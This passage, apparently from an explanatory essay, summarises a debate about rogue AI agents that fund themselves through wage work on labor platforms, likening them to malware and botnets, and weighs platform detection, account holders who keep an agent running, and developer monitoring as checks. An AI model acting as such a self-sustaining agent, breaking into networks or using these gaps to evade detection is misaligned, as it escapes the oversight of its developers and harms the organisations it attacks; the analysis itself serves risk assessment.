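Qu and colleagues reply that rare agents can still matter. They point out that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were marginal but had lasting effects. The comparison is weaker for agents that depend on wages, because malware runs on its victims' computers for free. But one highly capable agent could do serious damage without copying itself, for example by breaking into a company's network.

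Labor platforms could keep the population of agents supported by platform work small by catching most of them within a few months, which doesn't require a perfect test or a universal blacklist. That is probably enough if the risk comes from a large population. Platforms would have more trouble stopping a single dangerous agent, because one willing account holder might be enough to keep it running. The AI developer has a better chance of stopping it if the agent uses a model the developer can monitor.
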